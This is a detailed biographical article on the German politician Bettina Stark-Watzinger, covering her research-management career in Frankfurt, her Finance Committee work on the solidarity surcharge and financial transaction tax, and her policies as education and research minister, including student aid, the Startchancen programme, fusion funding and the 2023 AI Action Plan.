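# Bettina Stark-Watzinger: from economics and research management to Germany's research ministry

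## Economics degree, banking and research management, 1989 to 2017

Bettina Stark-Watzinger, born in Frankfurt in 1968, is a German economist and politician of the liberal, market-oriented Free Democratic Party (FDP). She managed finance research for eleven years before entering the Bundestag, the directly elected federal parliament, in 2017 at the age of 49. She sat there until 2025 and chaired its Finance Committee. She also led the FDP in Hesse, the federal state that includes Frankfurt. Germany's 16 states (Länder) have their own parliaments and governments and run the schools and universities. From 8 December 2021 to 7 November 2024 she was Federal Minister of Education and Research under Chancellor Olaf Scholz, in the "traffic-light" coalition of the centre-left Social Democrats (SPD, red), the FDP (yellow) and the Greens, named after the parties' colours.

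### The bank and the years in Britain

Stark-Watzinger left school in 1989 and studied economics until 1993 at Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz and Goethe University in Frankfurt. OpenSanctions, a database of officeholders, lists her degree as *Diplom-Volkswirtin*. The Diplom, roughly equivalent to a master's, was the usual German economics degree before the switch to bachelor's and master's courses. In 1994 she joined BHF Bank in Frankfurt, where she went through the trainee programme and worked as a regional manager.

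Her CVs differ on how long she stayed there. Her ministry, the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF), published one, *Bettina Stark-Watzinger*, and the federal government's website, Bundesregierung, has a near copy. An older one, also titled *Bettina Stark-Watzinger* (2019), comes from the Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung für die Freiheit, an FDP-aligned foundation whose board she joined in 2018.

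| | BMBF | Bundesregierung | Friedrich-Naumann-Stiftung für die Freiheit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BHF Bank | 1994–2001, including parental leave | 1994–2001, including parental leave | 1994–1997, trainee and regional manager |
| Break | 1997–2006, "career break" with continuing education and residence abroad | 1997–2006, "family break" with further education and time abroad | No entry |
| Britain | No country given | No country given | 1997–2006 |
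| 2008–2013 | Executive Director, House of Finance | Managing Director, House of Finance | *Geschäftsführerin* (manager) of a research institution, 2008–2017 |
| 2013–2017 | Administrative Director, SAFE | Managing Director, SAFE | Same entry |

The conflicting dates for her time at the bank may both be right. German law gives parents up to three years' leave per child and keeps their employment contract in force. If she stopped working at the bank in 1997 and her contract ended in 2001, one version gives the length of the contract and the other the time she actually worked. This is an inference, but it is hard to see how else a job and a career break could overlap for four years.

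Her time in Britain is harder to establish. The foundation's CV places her there for the full nine years and lists them under education, not employment. The ministry and government CVs mention time abroad only as part of the break, without separate dates. Some online biographies say she first worked in finance in London and that her years in Britain ended in 2001. The ministry's wording would fit either version. She joined the FDP in 2004, which a German living in Britain could do, though it fits slightly better with an earlier return. All three CVs show about three years of active work at the bank, and none names an employer in Britain.

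In 2006 she became academic manager of the department for finance, accounting, controlling and taxation at the European Business School, a private business school in Oestrich-Winkel, on the Rhine west of Frankfurt. She stayed two years. The title suggests that she organised the department rather than held a professorship in it.

### The House of Finance

Her next employer was the House of Finance at Goethe University. The name refers to a building on the university's Westend campus and, according to Goethe University Frankfurt (2024), to the community of researchers who work there. The building opened in May 2008. According to the House of Finance's *History*, it brought together the university's departments of finance and of money and macroeconomics, its specialists in corporate and financial law, and several existing institutes and schools, including Goethe Business School and the Center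 for Financial Studies, a research institute that dates back to 1967. In the third-quarter issue of the House of Finance's *HoF-Newsletter* (2009), the university's vice president, Rainer Klump, counted 30 chairs and 150 researchers.

In a brochure of the House of Finance (2010), the university's president said that about two thirds of the money came from firms and individuals, and the rest from public research grants and foundations. Over 100 companies and institutions had given money in the preceding three years, including Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, law firms, auditors, the Bundesbank, the European Central Bank and her former employer, BHF Bank. In 2011 the house also acquired an endowment. The House of Finance's *Foundation* gives the initial sum as €12 million and the founding donors as Deutsche Bank, DekaBank, DZ Bank, Helaba and the financial advice firm DVAG.

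A research centre that studies how to regulate banks and is funded largely by them has an obvious problem of independence. The university responded with a code of conduct for donors and a five-member advisory board that decides how to spend the foundation's proceeds. Donors do, however, sit on the foundation's board of trustees. It is difficult to judge from outside how well these safeguards worked. The researchers did at least take up awkward subjects. The first issue of the House of Finance's *HoF-Newsletter* (second quarter of 2009) had an article on whether there was a case for regulating bankers' pay and another on the crisis of fair value accounting, the practice of booking assets at current market prices.

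The crisis dominated the work of those years. One article in the next issue, by the economists Volker Wieland and Tobias Cwik, disputed the Obama administration's case for fiscal stimulus. Obama's advisers Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein had put the spending multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each extra dollar the government spends, at about 1.6. Cwik and Wieland put it at 0.5 to 0.6, which meant that each extra dollar of public spending displaced 40 to 50 cents of private spending. They estimated that the American package would create about 600,000 jobs instead of three to four million.

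Much of the gap came from different assumptions. Romer and Bernstein had assumed that interest rates would stay at zero permanently, while Cwik and Wieland assumed that the central bank would raise them from 2010 or 2011 and that households would save in expectation of higher taxes. Cwik and Wieland advised European governments to be sceptical of further stimulus and keep the money for rescuing the financial system. In the same issue, Thomas Laubach, another Frankfurt economist, summarised a contrary result by Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Sergio Rebelo, in which the multiplier reaches four or more if interest rates are stuck at zero and people expect prices to keep falling. Laubach thought those conditions unlikely in the euro area.

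Stark-Watzinger co-edited both issues and the House of Finance's *HOF-Newsletter* (2011), which covered insider trading and the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation after the crisis. The professors and their staff wrote the research articles, so these are not evidence of her own views on economics.

### SAFE

In January 2013 Goethe University and the Center for Financial Studies opened the research centre Sustainable Architecture for Finance in Europe (SAFE) inside the House of Finance, and Stark-Watzinger became its administrative director. The founders used "sustainable" to describe a financial system built for stability and growth, with little reference to the environment.

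The state of Hesse provided about three quarters of SAFE's grant funding, whereas the House of Finance had drawn two thirds of its funds from private sponsors. Hesse supports selected research centres through a competitive programme named LOEWE, and the first SAFE newsletter (2013) announced €13 million for the first three years. According to SAFE's final report (2025), the state granted €32,977,112 for 2013 to 2019, and other grant-givers provided €10,228,172.

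Up to 2015 the researchers mainly described the instruments and institutions of the financial system that had emerged from the crisis, and the institutions' motives. From 2016 they turned to the effects of the new rules and to what the financial system does for the wider economy.

Zeno Adams, Roland Füss and Reint Gropp studied how far trouble at hedge funds spreads to other institutions. They calculated value-at-risk, a standard estimate of how much an investor stands to lose in a bad period, for commercial banks, investment banks, hedge funds and insurers. They let the links between the four groups vary with the state of the market, because a bank with a large financial cushion can absorb a shock that would hurt it in a crisis. A one-point rise in hedge funds' value-at-risk raised that of investment banks by 0.09 points in normal times and by 0.71 points in times of distress. A measure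 that averages over calm and crisis misses most of the crisis effect. The three concluded that limiting supervision to deposit-taking banks might be a mistake.

In the other project, a legal study, Tobias Tröger looked at banks that operate across borders. Under the European rules of the time, a foreign subsidiary answered mainly to the host country's supervisor and a foreign branch mainly to the home country's, so a bank's choice of legal form also determined its main supervisor. Tröger proposed a strong home supervisor in every case, with separate powers for the host country if the bank did significant business there.

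By the end of 2019, SAFE's researchers had published 134 articles in refereed journals, 42 of them in the top two categories of the ranking they used, and the centre's policy staff had produced 66 longer policy papers. They wrote for the European Parliament and the federal finance ministry, among others, and held a workshop on public debt management with members of Hesse's state parliament. These totals include more than two years of output from after Stark-Watzinger left.

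### What an administrative director does

At a German research centre, the scientific director, almost always a professor, is responsible for deciding which questions to pursue, whom to appoint and what to tell governments. An administrative director manages the budget, employment contracts, premises and reports to funders. The CVs give only her titles, but SAFE's structure fits this division. Jan Pieter Krahnen, a professor of banking and finance, led the centre's research as director. Wolfgang König, also a professor, was on the executive board. The heads of the research departments had a strong say in running the centre, and the research agenda developed through workshops and discussions open to all the researchers.

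Stark-Watzinger's job still involved a good deal of administration. SAFE hired more than 70 researchers in its seven years of state funding, and at the end of 2019 it had about 50 full-time-equivalent posts, 36 of them funded by Hesse. The second round of state funding began in 2016, while she was in the job.

The ministry lists her as "Executive Director" of the House of Finance from 2008 to 2013, but the house's own English publications of 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2013 give that title to König. His German title was *Geschäftsführender Direktor*, according to the university's news report *Goethe-Universität gründet House of Finance-Stiftung*. An early brochure, Goethe University Frankfurt's *Excellence in finance for tomorrow’s markets*, gives the same title to another professor, Paul Bernd Spahn. Stark-Watzinger was *Geschäftsführerin*, the person who runs the business side, which the federal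 government translates more accurately as "Managing Director". Nothing suggests that she claimed the professors' post; two similar German titles were translated into English as the same one.

Some biographies also place her at the "Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE", a name the centre did not yet have when she worked there. The Leibniz Association is a group of independent research institutes, 95 of them in 2019, that receive long-term joint funding from the federal and state governments. Hesse applied for SAFE's admission in September 2017, the month Stark-Watzinger won her seat in the Bundestag. SAFE (2019) reported in January 2019 that the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises governments on research, had rated the centre's work "excellent". In May the federal and state governments agreed to the funding, according to *Neue Forschungseinrichtungen in der Bund-Länder-Förderung*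 (2019), a press release from the GWK, the conference where they decide such matters. The association's members voted in November, and SAFE (2019) gave 1 January 2020 as the date of entry.

She left SAFE more than two years before it became a Leibniz institute. Some of the work on the application was probably done while she was there, since preparing one takes more than a few weeks. SAFE's announcement of its admission quotes Krahnen and several politicians but does not mention her.

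### Is she a "finance economist"?

The label "economist" has some basis. Stark-Watzinger has an economics degree, trained at a bank, and worked alongside finance researchers for eleven years. In German, a woman with an economics degree may also call herself a *Volkswirtin* or *Ökonomin*.

In research, though, "finance economist" usually means someone who produces the findings, and none of the three CVs lists a doctorate, a research post or a publication for Stark-Watzinger. By comparison, Ulrike Malmendier, whom SAFE (2026) introduced as a "financial economist", is a Berkeley professor with doctorates from Harvard and Bonn and papers in the *Journal of Finance*.

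*Bettina Stark-Watzinger*, an unsigned profile on the petition site Change.org, credits her with a degree in international business administration from Vienna and a doctorate in business administration from Mannheim. The official CVs list neither. They place her in Mainz and Frankfurt from 1989 to 1993 and at BHF Bank the year after. The "continuing education" during her career break is unspecified and could in principle include further qualifications, but German politicians with a doctorate put the title in front of their name, and a research minister would have had good reason to do so.

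SAFE's first newsletter is even better evidence because it dates from before she was well known. It lists its editors as Dr. Muriel Büsser, Bettina Stark-Watzinger and Prof. Dr. Wolfgang König. A university publication that included her two colleagues' titles would hardly have omitted hers. The Mannheim doctorate is almost certainly an error, and there is no reason to blame her for it, since the profile is unsigned. "Economist" fairly describes her training, but "research manager" is more accurate for her work between 2006 and 2017.

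## Finance Committee chair and leader of the FDP in Hesse

Stark-Watzinger built her party career alongside her job at the university. She joined the FDP in 2004 and stood for the Bundestag in 2009 in Main-Taunus, a prosperous district between Frankfurt and Wiesbaden. In 2011 she became the party's district chair there and joined its state executive. In 2013 the FDP fell below the 5% threshold and lost all its seats in the Bundestag. As the party rebuilt in 2015, the new Hesse chair, Stefan Ruppert, made her general secretary, the official who runs the party's organisation and campaigns.

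She entered the Bundestag in 2017 through the state list. German voters have two votes, one for a constituency candidate and one for a party's state list. Norbert Altenkamp of the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU) won Main-Taunus. The FDP won no constituencies that year, so all 80 of its members entered through the lists.

She won party elections by large majorities. In April 2019 delegates elected her deputy chair in Hesse with 94.1%, according to the party's report *Auf in den Wahlkampf* (2019), while the other deputy got 67.6%. She joined the federal presidium, the party's inner leadership, in September 2020 with 95%, according to the FDP's *FDP wählt neues Team* (2020). In March 2021 she succeeded Ruppert as Hesse chair with 91.7%, and a day later the state party made her its lead candidate for the federal election, according to *Freie Demokraten bringen sich für den Bundestagswahlkampf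 in Stellung* (2021). From April 2023 she was also one of three deputies to the federal leader, Christian Lindner. Her party offices ended in 2025.

### Chairing the Finance Committee

Stark-Watzinger became chair of the Finance Committee in early 2018, a few months after entering parliament. Bundestag committees examine bills before the full parliament votes on them. The Finance Committee deals with taxes, customs, banks, insurers and capital markets, while a separate Budget Committee handles the federal budget. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 18. Sitzung*, a committee agenda from that autumn, included a tax bill, the annual report of the EU agency that winds up failing banks, and a report on the committee's trip to the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings in Bali.

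The parties divide the chairs according to size, which is how an opposition newcomer could get one. The chair calls and runs the meetings, prepares the agenda and signs the reports, but has one vote like every other member and cannot block a bill. In those years the CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU, and the SPD had the majority, and Olaf Scholz was finance minister.

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 14. Sitzung* (2018), a verbatim record, shows how Stark-Watzinger chaired a hearing on 27 June 2018. She explained that the 90 minutes would be divided into five-minute blocks, allotted by party size, and that each block had to include both question and answer. When members heckled a tax adviser, she reminded them that he had the floor and his time was running. The main bill under discussion was the FDP's own, but she introduced it neutrally and left the party's questions to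 her colleague Florian Toncar.

### The solidarity surcharge

That bill would have abolished the solidarity surcharge, an extra 5.5% on income and corporation tax bills that dates from the years after reunification. The FDP argued that the justification for the surcharge would disappear at the end of 2019, when a programme of aid for the eastern states expired. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court, supported this at the hearing, saying that such a levy needed grounds beyond those for ordinary income tax. Henning Tappe, a law professor at Trier, replied that the constitution sets no time limit and that the court had said so in 1972.

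The coalition wanted to exempt 90% of payers from the surcharge first and leave the rest to the next parliament. Stark-Watzinger objected in the magazine *Wirtschaftswoche* that the remaining surcharge would hit "not only the rich", because more than half of those affected were businesses and self-employed people.

At a second hearing, on 4 November 2019, money was the main obstacle to full abolition. (The Deutscher Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2019) lists her as chair on its cover, but her deputy, Albrecht Glaser of the right-wing AfD, presided.) Reiner Holznagel of the taxpayers' association put the remaining revenue at about €10 billion a year, since companies and some savers would keep paying. Tappe noted that the federal government keeps the whole surcharge but shares income tax with the states and municipalities, so to replace €10 billion it would have to raise €23.5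 billion in income tax. Antje Tillmann of the CDU said her party still wanted full abolition, but that the coalition partners could not agree on how to make up the loss.

The Bundestag passed the partial version that month, and it took effect in 2021. The FDP did not achieve full abolition even when it was in government. In December 2024, after leaving the coalition, it introduced another bill to abolish the surcharge, as it reported in *Strafsteuer auf Leistung muss abgeschafft werden* (2024). That week the Green member Katharina Beck defended the surcharge in *Rede von MdB Katharina Beck zur Steuerpolitik* (2024), arguing that only the top 10% still paid it and that schools and nurseries needed repairs. In March 2025 the Constitutional Court rejected the FDP's constitutional argument and upheld the surcharge, ruling that reunification still caused the federal government extra costs. The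 FDP's economic argument about the burden on businesses was not a question for the court.

### The financial transaction tax

Stark-Watzinger was her group's rapporteur on the financial transaction tax, meaning that she followed the proposal and drafted the party's position. The European Commission had proposed the tax in 2011 to make banks contribute to the costs of the financial crisis. It was to cover shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share). The EU's members could not all agree on it, and by 2019 Germany and France were proposing a much smaller version to a group of ten countries. Buyers would pay at least 0.2% on shares in companies headquartered in one of those countries and worth more than €1 billion.

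In May 2019, Stark-Watzinger, Dürr and colleagues called on the government to drop the planned financial transaction tax (*Großprojekt Finanztransaktionsteuer stoppen*, 2019). In June they submitted an almost identical motion, *Finanztransaktionssteuer stoppen* (2019). They mainly argued that professional traders could switch to untaxed derivatives, while small investors could not. They also argued that retirement funds would have to pay the tax when they bought shares, and that Scholz's start date of 2021 was unrealistic. A study by the consultancy Capgemini, which his own ministry had presented, had estimated that the technical work alone would take two and a half years.

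In January 2020, Stark-Watzinger, Dürr and colleagues argued in *Aktiensteuer darf nicht die Falschen treffen* that the share tax would also hurt companies. Newly issued shares were exempt, but their first buyers would offer less because they would expect the tax to apply on resale. This would make it more expensive for companies to raise equity, including banks, which the crisis had shown to need more of it.

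The SPD answered in the leaflet *Zocker sollen zahlen* (2020) ("Gamblers should pay") that taxpayers had rescued the banks in 2008 while share trading contributed nothing, and that small investors had no reason to worry. The Left and the Greens thought the new version of the tax was too weak and wanted derivatives included again. The Left saw higher trading costs as the purpose of the tax.

The tax's design supports her main point, since professionals can easily avoid a tax that exempts derivatives. She also cited an opinion by two Hohenheim professors that it would amount to a tax on small investors, though the FDP group had commissioned the opinion. The Bavarian business association vbw, another opponent, noted in *Irrweg Finanztransaktionsteuer* (2019) that the International Monetary Fund and the Bundesbank also expected the cost to fall on investors and companies. It put the German revenue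 at €1.2 billion a year. But the direct cost to a small saver would have been low, at €10 for someone who bought €5,000 worth of shares and kept them. Funds that trade often would have paid more, because the tax applied to every purchase.

Stark-Watzinger and her colleagues criticised Scholz for leaving out bonds and derivatives, but the FDP did not want a tax that included them either. Six days after the January motion, the committee voted on the Left's proposal for such a tax. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2020), which she signed as chair, the FDP voted against it because it would raise costs for the wider economy, small investors and people saving for retirement. Although the SPD had campaigned for a comprehensive tax for years, it also voted against the proposal, saying it wanted to wait for the European talks.

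Those talks failed. Austria, which coordinated the ten countries at ministerial level, had already rejected the German proposal, and the tax had not been introduced when Scholz's term as finance minister ended in 2021. Stark-Watzinger's side got the outcome it wanted, mostly because the countries in favour of the tax could not agree.

### Pensions and private investment

Scholz had planned to use the tax revenue for the *Grundrente*, a top-up for people with low pensions who had paid contributions for at least 33 years. Stark-Watzinger opposed both the tax and the new spending. In the January motion, she argued that with interest rates near zero, the government should encourage people to own securities so that they could provide for themselves. Her group put forward a wider plan for savers the same month. In March, the committee noted in a second *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses*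 (2020) that the FDP was concerned that Germans still preferred instant-access savings accounts.

The governing parties replied that people who had worked for decades deserved more than basic welfare. They passed the *Grundrente* in July 2020 and paid for it from the general budget. The FDP's alternative was to invest pension money in shares. Once the party was in government, the traffic-light coalition drafted a law for a state-run fund that would invest borrowed money and use the returns to support the pension system, but the coalition collapsed in 2024 before the Bundestag could pass it.

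Her fullest statement on the economy is an article she wrote with Till Mansmann, another FDP member from Hesse, for the state party's magazine, *frei.hessen*, in June 2020, early in the pandemic. They wanted companies to pay tax on profits in good years and receive refunds in bad ones. For two years, companies should also be able to deduct the full cost of new machinery and equipment immediately. To pay for the recovery, they wanted a freeze on new long-term spending that was not investment, including the *Grundrente*. They gave no rate or cost for the refunds, so the size of the scheme is hard to judge.

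The coalition passed milder versions that month, letting companies set up to €5 million of losses against the previous year's profits and allowing faster, but not immediate, write-offs. It did not adopt the spending freeze. In her speech as candidate for Hesse chair the following March, Stark-Watzinger said that the state had never been good at steering production and that private investors were the ones who took the risk.

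She had more success with employee shares. In December 2019, after the SPD had renewed its call for a wealth tax, she proposed talking about employee ownership instead as a way to narrow the wealth gap, according to the party's report *Koalition der Sollbruchstellen*. Workers could then receive €360 a year in company shares tax-free. The old coalition raised the limit to €1,440 in 2021, and the traffic-light coalition raised it to €2,000 from 2024. The second increase was part of the Future Financing Act, which the FDP (2023) also promoted as a way to give companies easier access to the capital market. In June 2021, Stark-Watzinger, Dürr and colleagues (2021) had called for more stock market flotations as a source of money for new technology in *Mehr Innovationen durch mehr Börsengänge (IPOs) ermöglichen*. Neither increase did much about the wealth gap for people whose employers offer no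 shares.

### The Budget Committee and the coalition talks

At the end of January 2020 Stark-Watzinger became a parliamentary secretary of the FDP group, and Katja Hessel, also of the FDP, succeeded her as chair of the Finance Committee. A parliamentary secretary, similar to a party whip, organises the group's work in the chamber and negotiates the timetable with the other parties. Stark-Watzinger did the negotiating as a member of the Council of Elders, which plans the Bundestag's business. The post is separate from that of a state secretary in a ministry.

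She also moved to the Budget Committee, where each parliamentary group assigns a rapporteur to every ministry's budget. She covered the research ministry, which spent about €20 billion a year. Rapporteurs question officials about individual items and propose changes, but the majority rarely accepts changes proposed by the opposition. She also belonged to the small panel that oversees the budgets of the three intelligence services.

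After the election of September 2021, in which the FDP won 11.5% of the vote, she was in the leadership group for the coalition talks with the SPD and the Greens, alongside Lindner, Volker Wissing and Marco Buschmann. Each party chose its own ministers, and the FDP named these four as its ministers on 24 November, the day the three parties presented their agreement. Lindner took finance, Wissing transport, Buschmann justice and Stark-Watzinger education and research.

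The FDP group's spokesmen for education and research, Jens Brandenburg and Thomas Sattelberger, were more obvious specialists than Stark-Watzinger, and they became her parliamentary state secretaries. But she knew the ministry's budget, had managed research centres, and had named digital education as a priority when she joined the presidium. She also led a state party and had just negotiated the coalition alongside Lindner. The negotiating role probably counted most, since all four negotiators got a ministry.

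### Leading the Hesse FDP from Berlin

Stark-Watzinger remained state chair while she was minister, but others did much of the visible work in Hesse. René Rock led the FDP group in the state parliament, and Stefan Naas was the lead candidate in the state election of 8 October 2023. The FDP got 5.0%, down from 7.5% in 2018, and its seats fell from eleven to eight. It cleared the 5% threshold by about 1,000 votes, according to FDP Hessen's *frei.hessen* (2023), and the result was not certain until late at night. The party became the smallest group in the parliament and stayed in opposition when the CDU replaced the Greens with the SPD as its coalition partner.

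The state party called the result unsatisfactory and attributed it largely to national politics. It wrote that it had no help from Berlin and that the CDU had campaigned against the federal government, which pushed state issues aside. Results in other states support this. The FDP had already dropped out of the state parliaments of Lower Saxony in 2022 and Berlin in 2023, and it lost its seats in Bavaria on the same day as the Hesse election. The party only just did better in Hesse than in those three states. Still, the explanation does not clear the state party's chair of responsibility, because she had been a member of that federal government for almost two years.

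## Policies as education and research minister, including AI

As minister, Stark-Watzinger could spend billions on research but had little say over schools. The states hire the teachers and write the curricula, and the constitution lets the federal government help pay for schools only for certain purposes. To change anything there, she had to offer money and get the 16 state governments to agree on how to use it. She had more control over research grants and over student aid, which the federal government regulates and has fully funded since 2015.

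In September 2022 the coalition promised every student €200 towards energy bills, but the payment was slow to arrive. No authority had a list of students' bank details, so the ministry and the states had to build an online portal. Applications opened in March 2023, when winter was almost over.

### Student aid and disadvantaged schools

BAföG is Germany's means-tested support for students, usually half grant and half interest-free loan. The number of recipients had been falling for years, and Stark-Watzinger wanted more students to qualify. Her first reform, in force from autumn 2022, raised the allowance for parents' income by 20.75% and the monthly rates by 5.75%. The maximum payment went up from €861 to €934.

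For 2024 she proposed a €1,000 starting grant for students from families on welfare and an extra semester of support, but no increase in the monthly rates. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023), the record of an education committee meeting, shows that Thomas Jarzombek, research spokesman of the opposition CDU/CSU, had already complained that students had received 5.75% more over three years, while people on basic welfare had received 25% more. The coalition's members of parliament then added a 5% rate increase to her bill, which raised the monthly maximum to €992.

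Jarzombek's comparison leaves out the higher income allowance, but price data support the complaint, since the basic rate rose by 11% between 2021 and 2024 while consumer prices rose by about 16%. The wider eligibility also had no lasting effect on the number of recipients. According to the Federal Statistical Office, about 613,000 people received BAföG in 2024, the fewest since 2000, although the second reform applied only from that autumn.

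Her largest school project was the Startchancen ("starting chances") programme for schools with many disadvantaged pupils. In national tests in 2021, 22% of fourth-graders had missed the minimum standard in mathematics and 19% in reading. Stark-Watzinger wanted to concentrate money on the schools with the greatest need instead of spreading it evenly. Talks with the states were difficult, and most of their education ministers stayed away from the education summit she held in March 2023. On 2 February 2024 the federal government and the states agreed that each side would pay up to €1 billion a year for ten years. The money goes to about 4,000 schools with a million pupils in total, and pays for buildings, extra staff such as social workers, and a budget that each school can spend itself.

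Teachers' unions objected that this left out nine schools in ten, and that the states could count some existing programmes towards their share. Both points are correct, and the second means that the €20 billion is not all new money. The first group of just over 2,000 schools started in August 2024. By the time it ends in 2034, the programme is meant to halve the proportion of their pupils who miss the minimum standards, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

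### Academic contracts and the transfer agency

German universities may employ researchers on fixed-term contracts for up to six years before the doctorate and six years after it. An evaluation for the ministry in 2022 found that 84% of the academic staff it covered at universities had fixed-term contracts, which lasted about 18 months on average. Stark-Watzinger argued that researchers should find out earlier whether they had a future in academia. In March 2023 her ministry proposed cutting the six years after the doctorate to three, but withdrew the proposal within days after professors and junior researchers protested.

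Her next draft allowed four years, plus two more only if the university promised a permanent job to those who met agreed goals. It also set minimum lengths for first contracts. Universities replied that they could not promise jobs they had no money for. Junior researchers and unions feared that a shorter limit without more permanent posts would push people out sooner. The critics had a strong point, because the bill created no posts. The cabinet approved the bill in March 2024, but the Bundestag had not passed it when the coalition broke up.

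The German Agency for Transfer and Innovation (DATI) was also unfinished when Stark-Watzinger left. The ministry had chosen Erfurt as its seat but had not founded it. The agency was supposed to help universities of applied sciences and smaller universities turn research into products and services with local partners. Critics doubted that Germany needed another funding agency and complained that the plans were vague. But a pilot scheme that opened in July 2023 showed there was demand, drawing almost 3,000 applications for about 300 grants of up to €300,000.

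### Fusion research and the Taiwan visit

In nuclear fusion, light atomic nuclei merge and release energy, as they do in the sun. In December 2022, lasers at an American laboratory delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power plant was still a long way off.

Stark-Watzinger thought Germany could build one of the first fusion plants because of its research institutes and its laser and optics companies. In September 2023 she announced an extra €370 million over five years, which brought planned fusion funding to more than €1 billion. The Fusion 2040 programme followed in March 2024 and supports both lasers and the older approach of confining hot gas with magnets. German fusion start-ups stood to gain from it, including Focused Energy, where she took a job after leaving office.

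Greens and environmental groups objected that fusion would come too late for Germany's target of climate neutrality by 2045 and that it drew attention away from wind and solar power. The CDU/CSU wanted to go further than Stark-Watzinger and had its own motion for "world-class" fusion research before the education committee. The sceptics are probably right about the climate target, since even a first plant in 2040 would supply very little of the country's electricity by 2045. Timing is a weaker objection to longer-term research. The next government planned to raise fusion funding to over €2 billion by 2029.

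In March 2023 Stark-Watzinger became the first German federal minister to visit Taiwan in 26 years. The two sides signed an agreement on scientific and technological cooperation, with semiconductors among the main subjects. China, which regards Taiwan as part of its territory, condemned the visit and lodged a protest. Stark-Watzinger described it as a specialist visit within her remit, and the government said its China policy had not changed.

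### The AI Action Plan

Stark-Watzinger outlined the AI Action Plan on 23 August 2023 and published it in full on 7 November. Silicon Saxony's *BMBF* (2023), a report by a technology industry network, quotes her as calling AI "the key technology of the 21st century" and paraphrases her as saying that government should promote AI and not demonise it, under clear rules but without overregulation. In her foreword to the plan, she complained that the public debate favoured extreme positions, treating AI as either a cure-all or a danger to humanity. She wrote that regulation or bans alone would not help and that Germany had to be able to develop its own systems.

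In the plan, the BMBF described German research as still among the world's best but weak at producing commercial results. Only 15% of German companies used AI. Private investment in AI in 2022 came to $2.35 billion in Germany, against $47.36 billion in the United States. The ministry already had 50 measures running and promised at least 20 more, in eleven fields of action:

- **Infrastructure:** basic research, new research directions, computing and data, and skills
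- **Application:** business, health, wider uses in society and science, and education
- **Conditions for success:** European cooperation, public dialogue, and regulation

Some of the goals were easy to check, such as overtaking Britain in AI publications and doubling the number of patents. The new measures included grants for more robust and efficient machine-learning models and for research groups led by women. The ministry also wanted to open public supercomputers to start-ups. It favoured research on small models and hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with other methods such as explicit rules, partly because, it said, large models had inherent limits. These included poor performance in mathematics, a weakness that later models have overcome.

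Stark-Watzinger promised more than €1.6 billion for AI over the legislative term, but the ministry's yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to only €1.19 billion. The CDU/CSU asked about the gap. According to the government's reply, *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (Bundesregierung, 2023), the total also included money already committed to projects and provisional authority to make further commitments. All of it depended on future budgets.

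The ministry also wrote that its AI budget had grown more than twentyfold, from €17.4 million in 2017 to a planned €427.2 million in 2023. Funding rose considerably, but the twentyfold figure exaggerates the increase because the ministry changed what it counted. Until 2022 it had reported only the extra money from the 2018 national AI strategy, while the plan also covered other projects with a clear link to AI. Almost half of the €483.3 million planned for 2024 came from a stimulus package that the previous government had adopted in 2020.

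The 150 AI professorships also already existed. The summary published in August listed "150 additional AI professorships" among its innovations. The CDU/CSU took this as a promise to create them and asked where they would be and who would pay. The federal government answered that universities had already created all 150 with the ministry's support since the 2018 strategy, which was adopted three years before Stark-Watzinger took office. The full plan in November correctly described them as existing posts.

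### The critics and the ministry's reply

The KI Bundesverband (2023), an association of about 400 AI companies, welcomed the plan in August but said Germany lacked implementation more than strategy papers. The previous government had raised the strategy's funding from €3 billion to €5 billion in 2020, but by May 2023 ministries had spent only €1.28 billion.

The criticism was fair, but most of it applied outside the research ministry. The federal government had budgeted only €3.5 billion of the €5 billion, and the research ministry received just over a third of the strategy money. Spending also picked up. According to the Bundesregierung (2024), the ministries had spent €1.57 billion by October 2023, and by March 2024 they had spent €1.97 billion and committed a further €1.04 billion. Together, the spent and committed money made up 86% of what was available, though the committed part had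 not yet been spent.

The other main complaint was that the plan covered just one ministry. Bitkom (2023), the association of Germany's digital industry, said in August that it was still unclear how the plan fitted into the government's overall AI strategy. Bitkom said action was most needed to get research results into companies, and that strict German data rules were holding AI back while the state was paying to promote it. When the full plan came out, Bitkom's *Drei Viertel der Deutschen sehen KI als Chance* (2023) repeated that both the funding and the link to the strategy were unclear.

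The full version disappointed the KI Bundesverband (2023) more than the outline had. The association had expected a breakdown of the €1.6 billion but found one short table, so it suspected that the ministry had counted projects with little connection to AI. It also wanted large data centres built specifically for AI, but the ministry planned only to expand existing supercomputing sites.

Mario Brandenburg, who had succeeded Thomas Sattelberger in 2022 as one of Stark-Watzinger's parliamentary state secretaries, presented the plan on the ministry's behalf at the committee meeting on 29 November 2023. He said it was meant to close gaps that the ministry could close quickly by itself, not to be a new national strategy. The older funding lines had not covered the robustness of generative models. He also said that Germany had computing capacity but distributed it badly, and that start-ups should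 therefore be able to test early models on public machines without depending on American cloud companies. Jarzombek called the plan "hot air" and a simulation of government work, and said that the one new thing he had heard was a funding line for generative AI.

Anna Christmann of the Greens defended the plan and accused the CDU/CSU of hot air in turn, because its government had announced the €5 billion and never provided it. Brandenburg's modest description of the plan was reasonable, but the research ministry shared responsibility for the missing update to the national strategy, which it oversaw with the economy and labour ministries. When asked for a timetable in March 2024, the federal government gave none.

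Education was one of the areas where Stark-Watzinger wanted Germany to lead in AI. The ministry could pay for research and encourage the states to write joint guidelines for schools, but it could not decide what happened in classrooms. Brandenburg told the committee that €92 million from the federal programme for digital equipment in schools was going to AI and that the ministry had increased funding for education research. Earlier that month, however, the federal government had said it planned no new grants in 2024 for education research on AI.

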